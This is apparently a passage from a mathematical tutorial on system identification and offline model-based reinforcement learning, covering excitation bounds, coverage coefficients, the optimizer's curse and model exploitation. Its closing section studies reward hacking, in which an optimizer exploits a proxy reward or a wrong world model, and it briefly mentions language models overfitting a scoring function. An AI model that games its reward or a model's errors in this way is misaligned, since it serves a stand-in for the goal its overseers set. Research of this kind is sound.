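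Simchowitz and colleagues prove a finite-sample version with a *small-ball* argument, which shows directly that $V$ is unlikely to be small. They cut the trajectory into blocks of $k$ steps and look at the state's component in one fixed direction. Fresh noise enters at every step, so by the second half of a block this component varies at least as much as $k/2$ steps of noise would make it vary, wherever the block started. A Gaussian variable is at least one standard deviation from zero with probability at least 0.3, whatever its mean. Averaged over the whole block, the probability is at least 0.15. Over many blocks, the sum of the squared components is very unlikely to be small. Repeating this for a fine enough grid of directions gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $V$.

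A mixing argument would instead show that $V$ is close to its average. The small-ball argument does not require this, because an unusually large state only adds excitation.

The result covers linear systems with $d$ state variables and Gaussian noise, provided that no eigenvalue of $A$ is larger than 1 in size. Let $\Gamma_k = \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} A^s(A^s)^\top$, which measures how far $k$ steps of unit noise spread the state. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is at most

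$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. A longer block makes $\Gamma_k$ larger and the bound tighter, but leaves fewer blocks, so the recording has to be longer before the bound applies. The smallest eigenvalue also limits the benefit of slow mixing: a system with one slow variable and one fast one is only as easy to learn as its least excited direction. The noise level cancels because noise excites the states as well as obscuring them. It doesn't cancel in the error of $b$ in the feedback example, where the noise adds nothing to the test signal.

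Tsiamis and colleagues illustrate the result by simulating systems with 25 state variables. Least squares did about as well on a single trajectory as on independently drawn states, even when correlations in the trajectory lasted a long time. They also review lower bounds showing that no other method can do much better when the inputs are random. Learning is harder when neither the noise nor the input reaches every state variable directly. If each variable drives the next in a chain, the number of steps needed to learn the system can grow exponentially with the chain's length.

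Bounds of this kind are too loose to serve as error bars. Their constants are large, and they often treat every direction as if it were the least excited one. *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Zhou and Tu, 2026) compares them with the exact error in the limit of long recordings, which depends on the inverse of the whole state covariance matrix. For some systems with $d$ state variables, the best earlier bounds overstate the squared error by a factor of $d$. Zhou and Tu prove finite-sample bounds that remove this gap for stable linear systems, apart from constant or logarithmic factors. However, their analysis covers only systems without inputs, and the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues covers the errors in $A$ and $B$ jointly. In the feedback example, a joint bound would not show that one combination of the parameters is known more than ten times as precisely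 as $b$.

### Bilinear and other nonlinear systems

The error formula still holds if $\phi$ contains nonlinear basis functions, as long as the true rule is a weighted sum of them. With nonlinear functions, however, it is less clear whether random inputs will excite every basis function.

In a *bilinear* system, some features are products of a state and an input. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit whose input is an adjustable conductance, which multiplies the voltage. Such products occasionally take very large values, but this does little harm because the proof needs only a lower bound on $V$. If the engineer can measure every state variable, random inputs reduce the error at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The theorem assumes that the system remains stable under any sequence of inputs from the chosen range. This condition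 is stronger than the one for linear systems because inputs can destabilise a bilinear system.

Incomplete measurements make the problem much harder because the engineer must predict outputs from a history of past inputs, and the features include products of inputs from different steps. A system with four state variables and two inputs has 14 features when it is fully measured. When it isn't, a nine-step history, which is about the length needed to recover the system's matrices, has more than 6,500 features.

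Random inputs are not enough to identify every nonlinear system, and earlier work found a counterexample that follows different linear rules in different regions. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that random inputs are enough if the features are *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials qualify. An analytic function that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere, so no combination of independent features can be zero throughout the region the data cover but nonzero elsewhere. The theorem also requires bounded noise with a continuous component and a system that stays stable under small disturbances. It allows a feedback controller with a random signal added, and the error again falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The paper also gives counterexamples with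 non-analytic features, some of which are infinitely differentiable.

A neural network with the smooth activation function GELU meets the condition on features if training adjusts only its last layer. The theorem does not cover training the earlier layers, or networks that use the piecewise-linear function ReLU.

Even where the theorem applies, the estimate can be too inaccurate to be useful. In the earlier example of a cubic term $cx^3$, with noise of 0.01 and 10,000 recorded states spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, $x^3$ looks much like a multiple of $x$, and the standard error of $c$ is about 0.66, or 13 times its true value of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of $c$ would take around 175 million steps. If the states were spread between −1 and 1 instead, 10,000 steps would give a standard error of 0.0007.

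Siriya, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Closed-Loop Identification of Sub-Exponentially Growing Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, don't require analyticity or stability. They let the state drift away as long as the inputs are bounded and the growth is slower than exponential. Their *regional excitation* condition requires the noise and test signal to vary the next features in every direction from any state in a given region. The error bound shrinks only while the trajectory stays in that region. In their simulation of a system with piecewise rules, the error stopped improving after some time. If the condition holds across the whole state space and growth is at most polynomial, the error falls as $\sqrt{\ln t / t}$ after $t$ steps.

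The arm and the block are harder still, because the block may stick, slide or tip, and each behavior follows its own rule. According to *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026), existing finite-sample results mainly cover linear systems, with or without switching, and nonlinear systems that do not switch.

### From parameter error to control cost

The simplest way to use an estimated model is *certainty equivalence*, in which the planner treats the estimates as exact. Suppose every estimate in a linear quadratic regulator is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Tsiamis and colleagues review a proof by Horia Mania and colleagues that the resulting controller's extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the controller to stabilise the real system. The error is squared because the cost is flat around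 its minimum, so a slightly wrong controller adds little cost. Since $\varepsilon$ falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the extra cost falls as $1/T$.

The proviso matters a great deal in the feedback example. With an estimate $\hat b$, the one-step planner multiplies the real state by $0.6 - 0.3/\hat b$, as before. The loss here is the average squared state, with no penalty on the input.

| Estimate of $b$ (true value 0.5) | Multiplier of the real state | Cost above the minimum |
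|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.015% |
| 0.40 | −0.15 | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 19% |
| 0.20 | −0.90 | 426% |
| 0.15 | −1.40 | no limit |

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the extra cost by a factor of about 150. With the weak test signal and 10,000 steps, about 0.1 per cent of recordings give an estimate low enough to make the state diverge. With 2,500 steps, the standard error is 0.2 and the share rises to about 6 per cent.

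*Robust* design guards against this by looking for one controller that stabilises every system within the error bounds. It is safer when the model is coarse, but its guarantee is weaker once the model is good. Its performance falls short of optimal by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, so the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. When Tsiamis and colleagues wrote their survey, nobody knew whether the weaker guarantee was inherent in robust design or due to the method of proof.

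If the engineer has 2,500 steps and estimates $b$ at 0.15, certainty equivalence makes the state diverge. An interval of two standard errors runs from −0.25 to 0.55, so the data don't establish the sign of $b$. Any change to the old controller that would help if $b$ were positive would do harm if $b$ were negative. The controller with the best worst case is therefore the old one, $u = -0.8x$, which keeps the system stable at a cost 56 per cent above the minimum. Once further data move the whole interval above zero, the worst-case rule gives the same controller as certainty equivalence.

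## How well the data cover a plan: bounds from offline reinforcement learning

The error formula for linear models works because the engineer knows the form of the system. Bounds from offline reinforcement learning usually assume less about the system's form and depend instead on how well the data cover the plan.

Let $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the real distribution of the next state and $\hat P$ the model's version of it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ in the real world, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the model predicts. Suppose the reward function is known and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no total exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$.

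### The simulation lemma

Let $G_t$ be the expected return of $\pi$ in an episode where the real world produces the first $t$ transitions and the model produces the rest. Then $G_0 = \hat J(\pi)$, and $G_t$ approaches $J(\pi)$ as $t$ grows, so $J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)$ is the sum of the differences $G_{t+1} - G_t$ over all $t \ge 0$.

Each step changes only one transition. Both episodes reach $(s_t, a_t)$ through the real world. The model then produces the next state in one of them, and the real world produces it in the other. From there both continue in the model, where the rest of the episode is worth $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. Therefore

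$$G_{t+1} - G_t = \gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad \Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\big[\hat V(s')\big]$$

Now add up the steps, using the discounted occupancy $d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$:

$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[\Delta(s,a)\big]$$

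This is the *simulation lemma*, in the exact form that Jiang gives in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first version to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The gap is a sum of one-step errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action in the real world.

To turn this into a bound, measure the one-step error by the *total variation* distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat P$ assign to any event. Since $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$,

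$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\big]$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest possible return is 100. An average error of 0.001 allows a gap of 9.9, and an error of 0.01 allows a gap of 99, which makes the bound almost uninformative. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) gives a tighter bound by tracking the probability that the real and predicted paths have diverged. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the paths can stay together for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For an error of 0.01, this reduces the bound from 99 to about 50.

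Total variation suits models that output probabilities, but many learned models predict a single next state. If the block stops at 15.0 centimetres and the model predicts 15.1, the two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 1, the maximum. Jiang points out that we can then infer little about the return from a small squared error unless $\hat V$ is smooth. If $\hat V$ changes by at most $L$ per centimetre, then $|\Delta|$ is at most $L$ times the error in centimetres. Near the edge of the table, $L$ must be large because one more centimetre can make the block fall.

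*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version for deterministic models that requires $\gamma L_f(1 + L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_f$ limits how strongly the real system's next state responds to small changes and $L_\pi$ limits how strongly the policy's chosen action does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this condition allows a small displacement of the block to grow by at most about 1 per cent per step.

### From the policy's states to the recorded ones

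To replace the lemma's weighting, $d_\pi$, with that of the data, $d_b$, multiply and divide by $d_b$. For any non-negative error $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[e] = \sum_{s,a} d_b(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}\,e(s,a) \;\le\; C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{d_b}[e], \qquad C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}$$

$C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient in its simplest, *tabular* form. It equals 1 if the data match the policy's occupancy exactly and is infinite if the policy visits something the data never contain.

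For the block recordings in which one push in a hundred met a corner, a plan made up entirely of such corner pushes has a coefficient of 100. The average held-out error was about 1.5 millimetres, so the plan's average error is at most about 150 millimetres. The actual average was 50 millimetres. The bound is three times too large because it must cover the case where corner pushes caused all of the held-out error.

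The coefficient also determines how much data a plan needs. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that if the class of models contains the true one, maximum-likelihood training shrinks the average squared error under $d_b$ in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions. Reweighting from $d_b$ to the policy's own distribution then gives a typical error of about $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$. A policy with a coefficient ten times as large therefore needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee.

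### Ten right choices in a row

In a chain of states numbered by depth from 0, one of two actions at each depth leads one step deeper and the other ends the episode. Depth 10 holds a prize of unknown average value. If the behaviour policy picks the action that leads deeper half the time, it reaches the prize in about 1 of every $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ episodes, or about 10 times in 10,000. A plan that always picks that action reaches the prize every time, so its coefficient is 1,024 when occupancies are compared step by step.

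Suppose the prize is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. With ten visits, the standard error of its estimated average value is about 0.15. If the same prize were at depth 1, it would get about 5,000 visits, and the standard error would be 0.006. Reaching that standard error at depth 10 would take about 5 million episodes.

A better algorithm would not help here. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument for problems with few states. Two worlds that differ only in the reward at the worst-covered state produce identical data until the data include that state, which takes about $C$ samples on average. In the chain, even 1,024 episodes have a 37 per cent chance of containing no visit to the prize.

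A long chain does not by itself make the coefficient large. If the operator picks the right action 90 per cent of the time, 35 per cent of episodes reach depth 10 and the coefficient falls to 2.9. The coefficient is also small if the wrong action reduces the reward but still leads one step deeper. Every episode then passes through every depth, so even a random behaviour policy gives a coefficient of 2.

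Jiang and Xie contrast this kind of coverage with what *importance sampling* needs. Importance sampling estimates a policy's return by reweighting whole recorded episodes, without using the fact that different episodes pass through the same states. In the modified chain, its weights would still reach 1,024, because only 1 episode in 1,024 contains all ten right actions.

### Every policy, or one good one

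A planner compares many policies in the model and picks the one with the highest predicted return, $\hat\pi$. Its regret against some other policy $\pi'$ has three parts:

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi')\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle part is at most zero if the search succeeded. The simulation lemma bounds the other two, one using the coefficient of $\pi'$ and the other that of $\hat\pi$. Ross and Bagnell prove a bound of this form and show that it is tight. They consider the first coefficient unavoidable, since no learner can be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time where there are few data. The second coefficient is harder to accept because nobody knows which policy the planner will pick until the model exists, so a guarantee made in advance has to hold for every policy it might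 pick.

This requirement, *all-policy coverage*, is hard to meet. Ross and Bagnell note that the best data for it are often spread uniformly over all states and actions, in which case the coefficient can grow with their number. In some worlds no dataset would be good enough. Suppose each sequence of ten two-way choices leads to its own final state. No matter how an engineer divides the recordings among the 1,024 final states, at least one state gets at most 1/1,024 of them, so the plan that leads there has a coefficient of at least 1,024.

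*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines *coverability* as the lowest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. It is much lower for the original chain than for the tree. Each step of the chain has only three cases (the right action, the wrong action, and an episode that has already ended), and dividing the recordings equally among them gives a coefficient of 3 for every policy. Random episodes covered the chain poorly, but someone who knew the chain could have designed data that covered it well.

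*Single-policy coverage*, which requires only that the data cover one good policy, is enough if the planner is pessimistic. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) start with a set $\mathcal M$ of candidate models and find the one that makes the recorded transitions most likely. They keep every candidate whose average squared total variation distance from that model, over the recorded states and actions, is at most a threshold $\xi$. Each policy's score $J^-(\pi)$ is its lowest return under any remaining candidate, and the planner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score.

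If the true model is among the remaining candidates, $J^-(\pi)$ never exceeds the real return. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$, it follows that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J^-(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J^-(\pi^*)$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last expression depends only on how well the data pin down the return of $\pi^*$, and the coefficient of $\hat\pi$ has disappeared. Uehara and Sun prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all comparison policies at once,

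$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger_{\pi^*}\,\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, $|\mathcal M|$ the number of candidate models, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $c$ and $c'$ are universal constants whose values the theorem leaves open. The coefficient takes a *model-class* form:

$$C^\dagger_{\pi^*} = \max_{P'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^*}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{d_b}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2\big]}$$

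It never exceeds the tabular coefficient and can be much smaller, because it counts only the errors that some model in $\mathcal M$ could make.

The theorem assumes that the set $\mathcal M$ contains the true model and that the reward is known and lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the recorded state-action pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which a single long trajectory does not provide. The threshold $\xi$ is a constant times $\ln(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$, and the planner must solve the nested search over policies and models exactly, which is often impractical. If $\mathcal M$ is infinite, a closely related version of the result replaces $|\mathcal M|$ with a measure of the complexity of $\mathcal M$.

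The comparison policy doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose the chain has a smaller prize at depth 3. A plan that collects it and then ends the episode has a coefficient of 16, compared with 1,024 for the plan that goes to depth 10. With the same data, the regret bound against the shorter plan is one eighth of the bound against the longer one. A pessimistic planner may therefore have a good guarantee against the shorter plan but a nearly meaningless one against the longer plan.

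Single-policy coverage is still a standard assumption, as in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for problems with a finite number of states $|\mathcal S|$ and $H$ steps, on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2C/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return, where $C$ is the optimal policy's coefficient.

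### The link with excitation

With continuous states, the tabular coefficient can be infinite even when prediction is easy. In the feedback example, the controller $u = -2x$ keeps the pair $(x,u)$ on a line. Recordings made with a continuous random test signal almost never fall exactly on that line, so the ratio of densities is infinite, but a linear model can still predict well on the line.

The model-class form handles this case. If the parameters of a linear candidate differ from the true ones by $v$, its prediction at features $\phi$ is off by $v^\top\phi$, and its average squared error is $v^\top\Sigma v$ with $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$. The largest possible ratio between the error under the policy and the error under the data is therefore

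$$C_{\text{lin}} = \max_{v}\;\frac{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{policy}}\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{data}}\, v}$$

Uehara and Sun call this the *relative condition number*. Apart from regularization, $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the matrix $V$ from the least-squares formula, divided by the number of steps, so the denominator measures how strongly the data excited the direction $v$. The numerator measures how much the policy uses that direction. The coefficient is infinite exactly when the policy uses a direction that the data never excited.

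If the data pass the rank test on states and inputs, the denominator is never zero, and the coefficient is finite for every policy that keeps the state bounded. If the data fail the test, the coefficient is still finite for policies that stay within the excited directions. Coverage therefore depends on both the data and the policy, whereas excitation depends only on the data.

In the feedback example, take $v = (0.8,\ 1)$. Then $v^\top\phi = 0.8x + u$, which the old controller kept at zero throughout the recordings, so the denominator is zero. Under $u = -2x$, $v^\top\phi = -1.2x$, so the numerator is positive and the coefficient is infinite. Under the old controller, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the coefficient is 1. The data also cannot distinguish models that differ by a multiple of $v$, such as the true pair $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ and the wrong pair $(0.68,\ 0.1)$, which differ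 by $0.4\,v$.

In the recorded data, $0.8x + u$ equals the random test signal $e$, so the denominator is the variance of $e$. With noise of 0.1, the coefficient of $u = -2x$ is about 145 when the signal is 0.01 and about 2 when it is 0.1. Dividing these coefficients by the 10,000 recorded steps and taking square roots gives 0.12 and 0.014, the standard errors found earlier for predictions at $u = -2$.

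*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the corresponding split for systems with several states and inputs. Under a feedback controller $u = Kx$, the predictions of a candidate $(A', B')$ differ from those of the true system $(A, B)$ only through $(A'-A) + (B'-B)K$. Adding noise to the input introduces a separate term that depends only on $B'-B$.

### When coverage is not enough

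Uehara and Sun's bound contains $\ln|\mathcal M|$, and a set of models may have to be enormous to include one that describes a complicated world. Many algorithms therefore estimate a *value function* $Q(s,a)$ instead of a model. This function gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. In theory, estimating it needs a much smaller set of candidates. Researchers long wondered whether good coverage would be enough for such an algorithm if its set contained the true value function, a condition known as *realizability*.

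Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that no sample size that depends only on coverage, the discount factor and the set of candidate value functions is enough to guarantee low regret. They constructed a family of worlds with two actions per state and a set of only two candidate functions, which contains the value function of every policy. The coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times $|\mathcal S|^{1/3}$ samples has, in some of these worlds, a regret of at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible return. The number of states can be arbitrarily large, so the number of samples needed can be too.

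The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*. The data include states that no policy can reach, and a learner cannot tell them apart from the states that matter. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem using only data that policies could produce. In that case, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon. These results are consistent with the model-based bound, because a set of models that contains every world in the construction must be so large that $\ln|\mathcal M|$ grows with the number of states.

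These constructions give the learner separate transitions, but Jia and colleagues show that complete episodes would not help it evaluate a given policy. If every candidate function assigns two states the same value and neither state appears twice in the data, a learner can do no better than treat them as one state. The merged world can contain routes that don't exist in the real one. In one of their examples, the coefficient grows no faster than the cube of the horizon in the real world but exponentially in the merged world, and the number of samples needed also grows exponentially.

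*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) adds another common condition, *Bellman completeness*, which requires the result of the one-step update used in value learning to stay within the available set of functions. Even combined with single-policy coverage, this is not enough. In the paper's example, the first action leads into one of two large groups of states. The recorded final action earns the full reward from one group, but earning it from the other requires one of two final actions that the data never contain.

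All states in both groups have the same optimal value, so the learner cannot tell from the optimal values which group is safe. The better first action also earns a slightly higher immediate reward, by $\Delta$. The learner needs either about $1/\Delta^2$ samples to detect that difference or about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ samples to see the same intermediate state as both an outcome and a starting point. The optimal policy's coefficient is at most 2 throughout.

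*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) proves a positive result under stronger assumptions. It assumes complete trajectories, all-policy coverage, and value functions that are linear in $d$ known features for every policy. Its algorithm then runs in polynomial time, and the number of trajectories it needs is polynomial in the horizon, $d$ and the coverage coefficient. When *A Tutorial* appeared in 2025, nobody had settled whether single-policy coverage could replace all-policy coverage in a similar setting.

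Data that excite every feature direction are also not enough when only the value function is linear in the features. Foster and colleagues cite a two-state world in which even an infinite amount of such data does not determine the best policy. Exciting every direction is enough when the transitions themselves are linear in the features, because the data then determine the whole model. A linear value function does not restrict the transitions in this way. For this case, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coefficient based on a compressed linear system that describes how the features evolve from step to step. The coefficient measures how well the data cover the directions this system visits.

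### An unknown coefficient

A planner usually cannot compute $C_\pi$, because it depends on where the policy would go in the real world, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Jiang and Xie mention one exception, a problem with a single state, where the coefficient of an action is one divided by its frequency in the data. Uehara and Sun's algorithm doesn't need the coefficient as an input, but its user still doesn't learn how large the regret might be, because that depends on the coefficient of an unknown optimal policy.

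In a longer version of the chain, 10,000 random episodes would typically get no deeper than about 13. Suppose the best prize they reach is at depth 3. The recordings are then equally consistent with a coefficient of 16, if the optimal policy is to collect that prize and stop, and with a coefficient above a million, if there is a bigger prize at depth 20.

For linear features, the planner can compute $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ from the recordings, but it has to estimate $\Sigma_{\text{policy}}$ from the model's own rollouts. If the planner in the feedback example uses the wrong pair $(0.68,\ 0.1)$, its rollouts settle at zero while the real state diverges, so its estimate of $\Sigma_{\text{policy}}$ is far too small.

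## Why an optimizer finds a model's errors, and how far ahead it can safely plan

Poorly covered plans can do a lot of damage even when they are a small share of the candidates, because the planner picks the one with the highest predicted value. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans that would all work equally well. The training data cover 290 of them, and the model's errors in predicting their value have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 lie outside the data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so the model isn't biased towards either group.

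Since the plans are equally good, the planner picks the one with the largest error. The largest of 290 standard normal draws averages about 2.87, so the model overestimates the best-looking covered plan by about 0.29. The error of any one uncovered plan is below 0.29 with probability 0.613, and all ten are below it with probability $0.613^{10} \approx 0.0075$. The planner therefore picks an uncovered plan about 99 per cent of the time, although only 3 per cent of the candidates are uncovered. The largest of the ten uncovered errors averages 1.54, so the chosen plan does about 1.5 worse than predicted.

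Decision analysts call this disappointment the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate then falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average (the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces this example). In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values become more spread out.

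Disappointment alone costs nothing if the plans are equally good. But suppose the uncovered plans are really worse by 1. The planner still picks one of them 65 per cent of the time, and a more thorough search makes this more likely:

| Candidates | Uncovered | Picks an uncovered plan, if all are equally good | Picks an uncovered plan, if those are worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 42% | 11% |
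| 300 | 10 | 99% | 65% |
| 3,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### More search, longer rollouts and more actions

The expected largest of $N$ normal errors with standard deviation $s$ is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this bound to analyse how language models overfit to a scoring function. The bound grows slowly with $N$ but in direct proportion to $s$. Increasing $N$ from 100 to 10,000 raises the expected largest error only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations, whereas an uncovered plan in the example has ten times the standard deviation of a covered one.

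Some model errors are rare and large. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, one model predicted that a robot's gripper would pick up a cube even when the grasp missed it. A planner can exploit such an error only if its search finds it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about *best-of-n* selection, which draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If one candidate in 1,000 triggers the error, 100 draws include it about 10 per cent of the time, while the 9,000 rollouts that CEM or MPPI may use for a single decision would include it almost every time. Best-of-n can only return plans that its proposal distribution produces, whereas CEM and gradient descent shift their proposals towards high predicted scores and can reach plans that the initial distribution would almost never produce.

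A planner can also search too little, because a small sample may contain no good plan. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a regret bound for best-of-n that applies once $n$ is at least proportional to the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, up to a logarithmic factor. Increasing $n$ further raises the risk of overfitting, because more candidates come from the tail of the distribution, where the scoring function is less accurate.

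Longer rollouts give the planner more errors to add up and more plans to choose from. Suppose the error in each step's predicted reward has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent of the others. The total error of a plan fixed in advance then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{H}$ after $H$ steps. With $k$ possible actions per step there are $k^H$ plans, so the limit on the expected largest error becomes

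$$\sigma\sqrt{H}\,\sqrt{2\ln k^H} = \sigma H\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

The typical error of a fixed plan grows with the square root of the horizon, but the limit on the best-looking plan's error grows in proportion to the horizon. With four possible actions at each of 25 steps, the typical error is $5\sigma$ and the limit is about $42\sigma$. Errors in real rollouts can be larger because they also compound.

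A richer action space raises $k$ and makes coverage harder. If the recorded commands in the block example fill 90 per cent of each coordinate's range, a random plan with twenty coordinates has a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, of staying within all the recorded ranges.

### Reversed rankings

*Model exploitation* usually refers to what an optimizer does, as in *RENEW* (2026). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead defines it as a relation between the model and reality. With $J$ for the real value of a policy and $\hat J$ for the predicted one, a model is *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

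$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The definition concerns rankings, so a model that overestimates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable, however large the amount.

The paper's main theorem is that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies contains an open subset and the model and reality are *non-trivial* and *non-equivalent*. A policy here is a list of action probabilities for each state. An open subset contains some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with all policies that differ only slightly from it. Non-trivial means that the policies don't all have the same value, and non-equivalent means that the ranking of policies by value isn't exactly the same in the model as in reality.

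A model could rank policies differently without reversing any pair, by predicting ties between policies that are not really tied, so the last condition does not assume the conclusion. The theorem rules out such ties for sets of policies that contain an open subset.

The proof compares the gradients of $J$ and $\hat J$, which point in the directions in policy space where each value rises fastest. Let $g$ and $\hat g$ be the two gradients at some policy, scaled to length 1. If they point in different directions, take $v = g - \hat g$. Then

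$$g\cdot v = 1 - g\cdot\hat g > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat g\cdot v = g\cdot\hat g - 1 < 0$$

so a small step along $v$ raises the real value and lowers the predicted one. The policies on either side of the starting point, a small step forwards and a small step back, are a reversed pair.

In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. For a finite number of states and actions, the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that agree on any small region also agree for all policies that give every action a positive probability. The paper shows that $\hat J$ must then be an increasing function of $J$, so the model ranks every policy correctly, and $\hat J$ and $J$ are equivalent.

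The theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best value, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. However, a reversal between two policies that are both within 0.01 of the best real value lowers the real value by at most 0.01. Reversals can also be very slight. If the gradients are one degree apart, the real value rises along $v$ at less than 1 per cent of its fastest rate.

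### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition adapts one for reward functions from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022), which calls a stand-in for the true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. Reward hacking involves a wrong reward in a fixed environment, whereas model exploitation involves wrong predicted transitions with the correct reward. The paper also proves the same kind of impossibility result for rewards, which is a special case of the newer theorem.

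Their proof doesn't apply to world models. A policy's value is linear in the reward, because it is the sum of the rewards at each state and action, weighted by how often the policy goes there. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because changing a transition also changes where the policy goes from then on. Rewards can also be any numbers, while transition probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1.

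*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking, by constructing a wrong reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies. But not every case of reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation. If the true reward is 1 for pressing a left button and the wrong reward is 1 for pressing a right button, whatever the state, then the wrong reward reverses the ranking of "always left" and "always right". No transition model can reverse it, because the next state has no effect on the reward.

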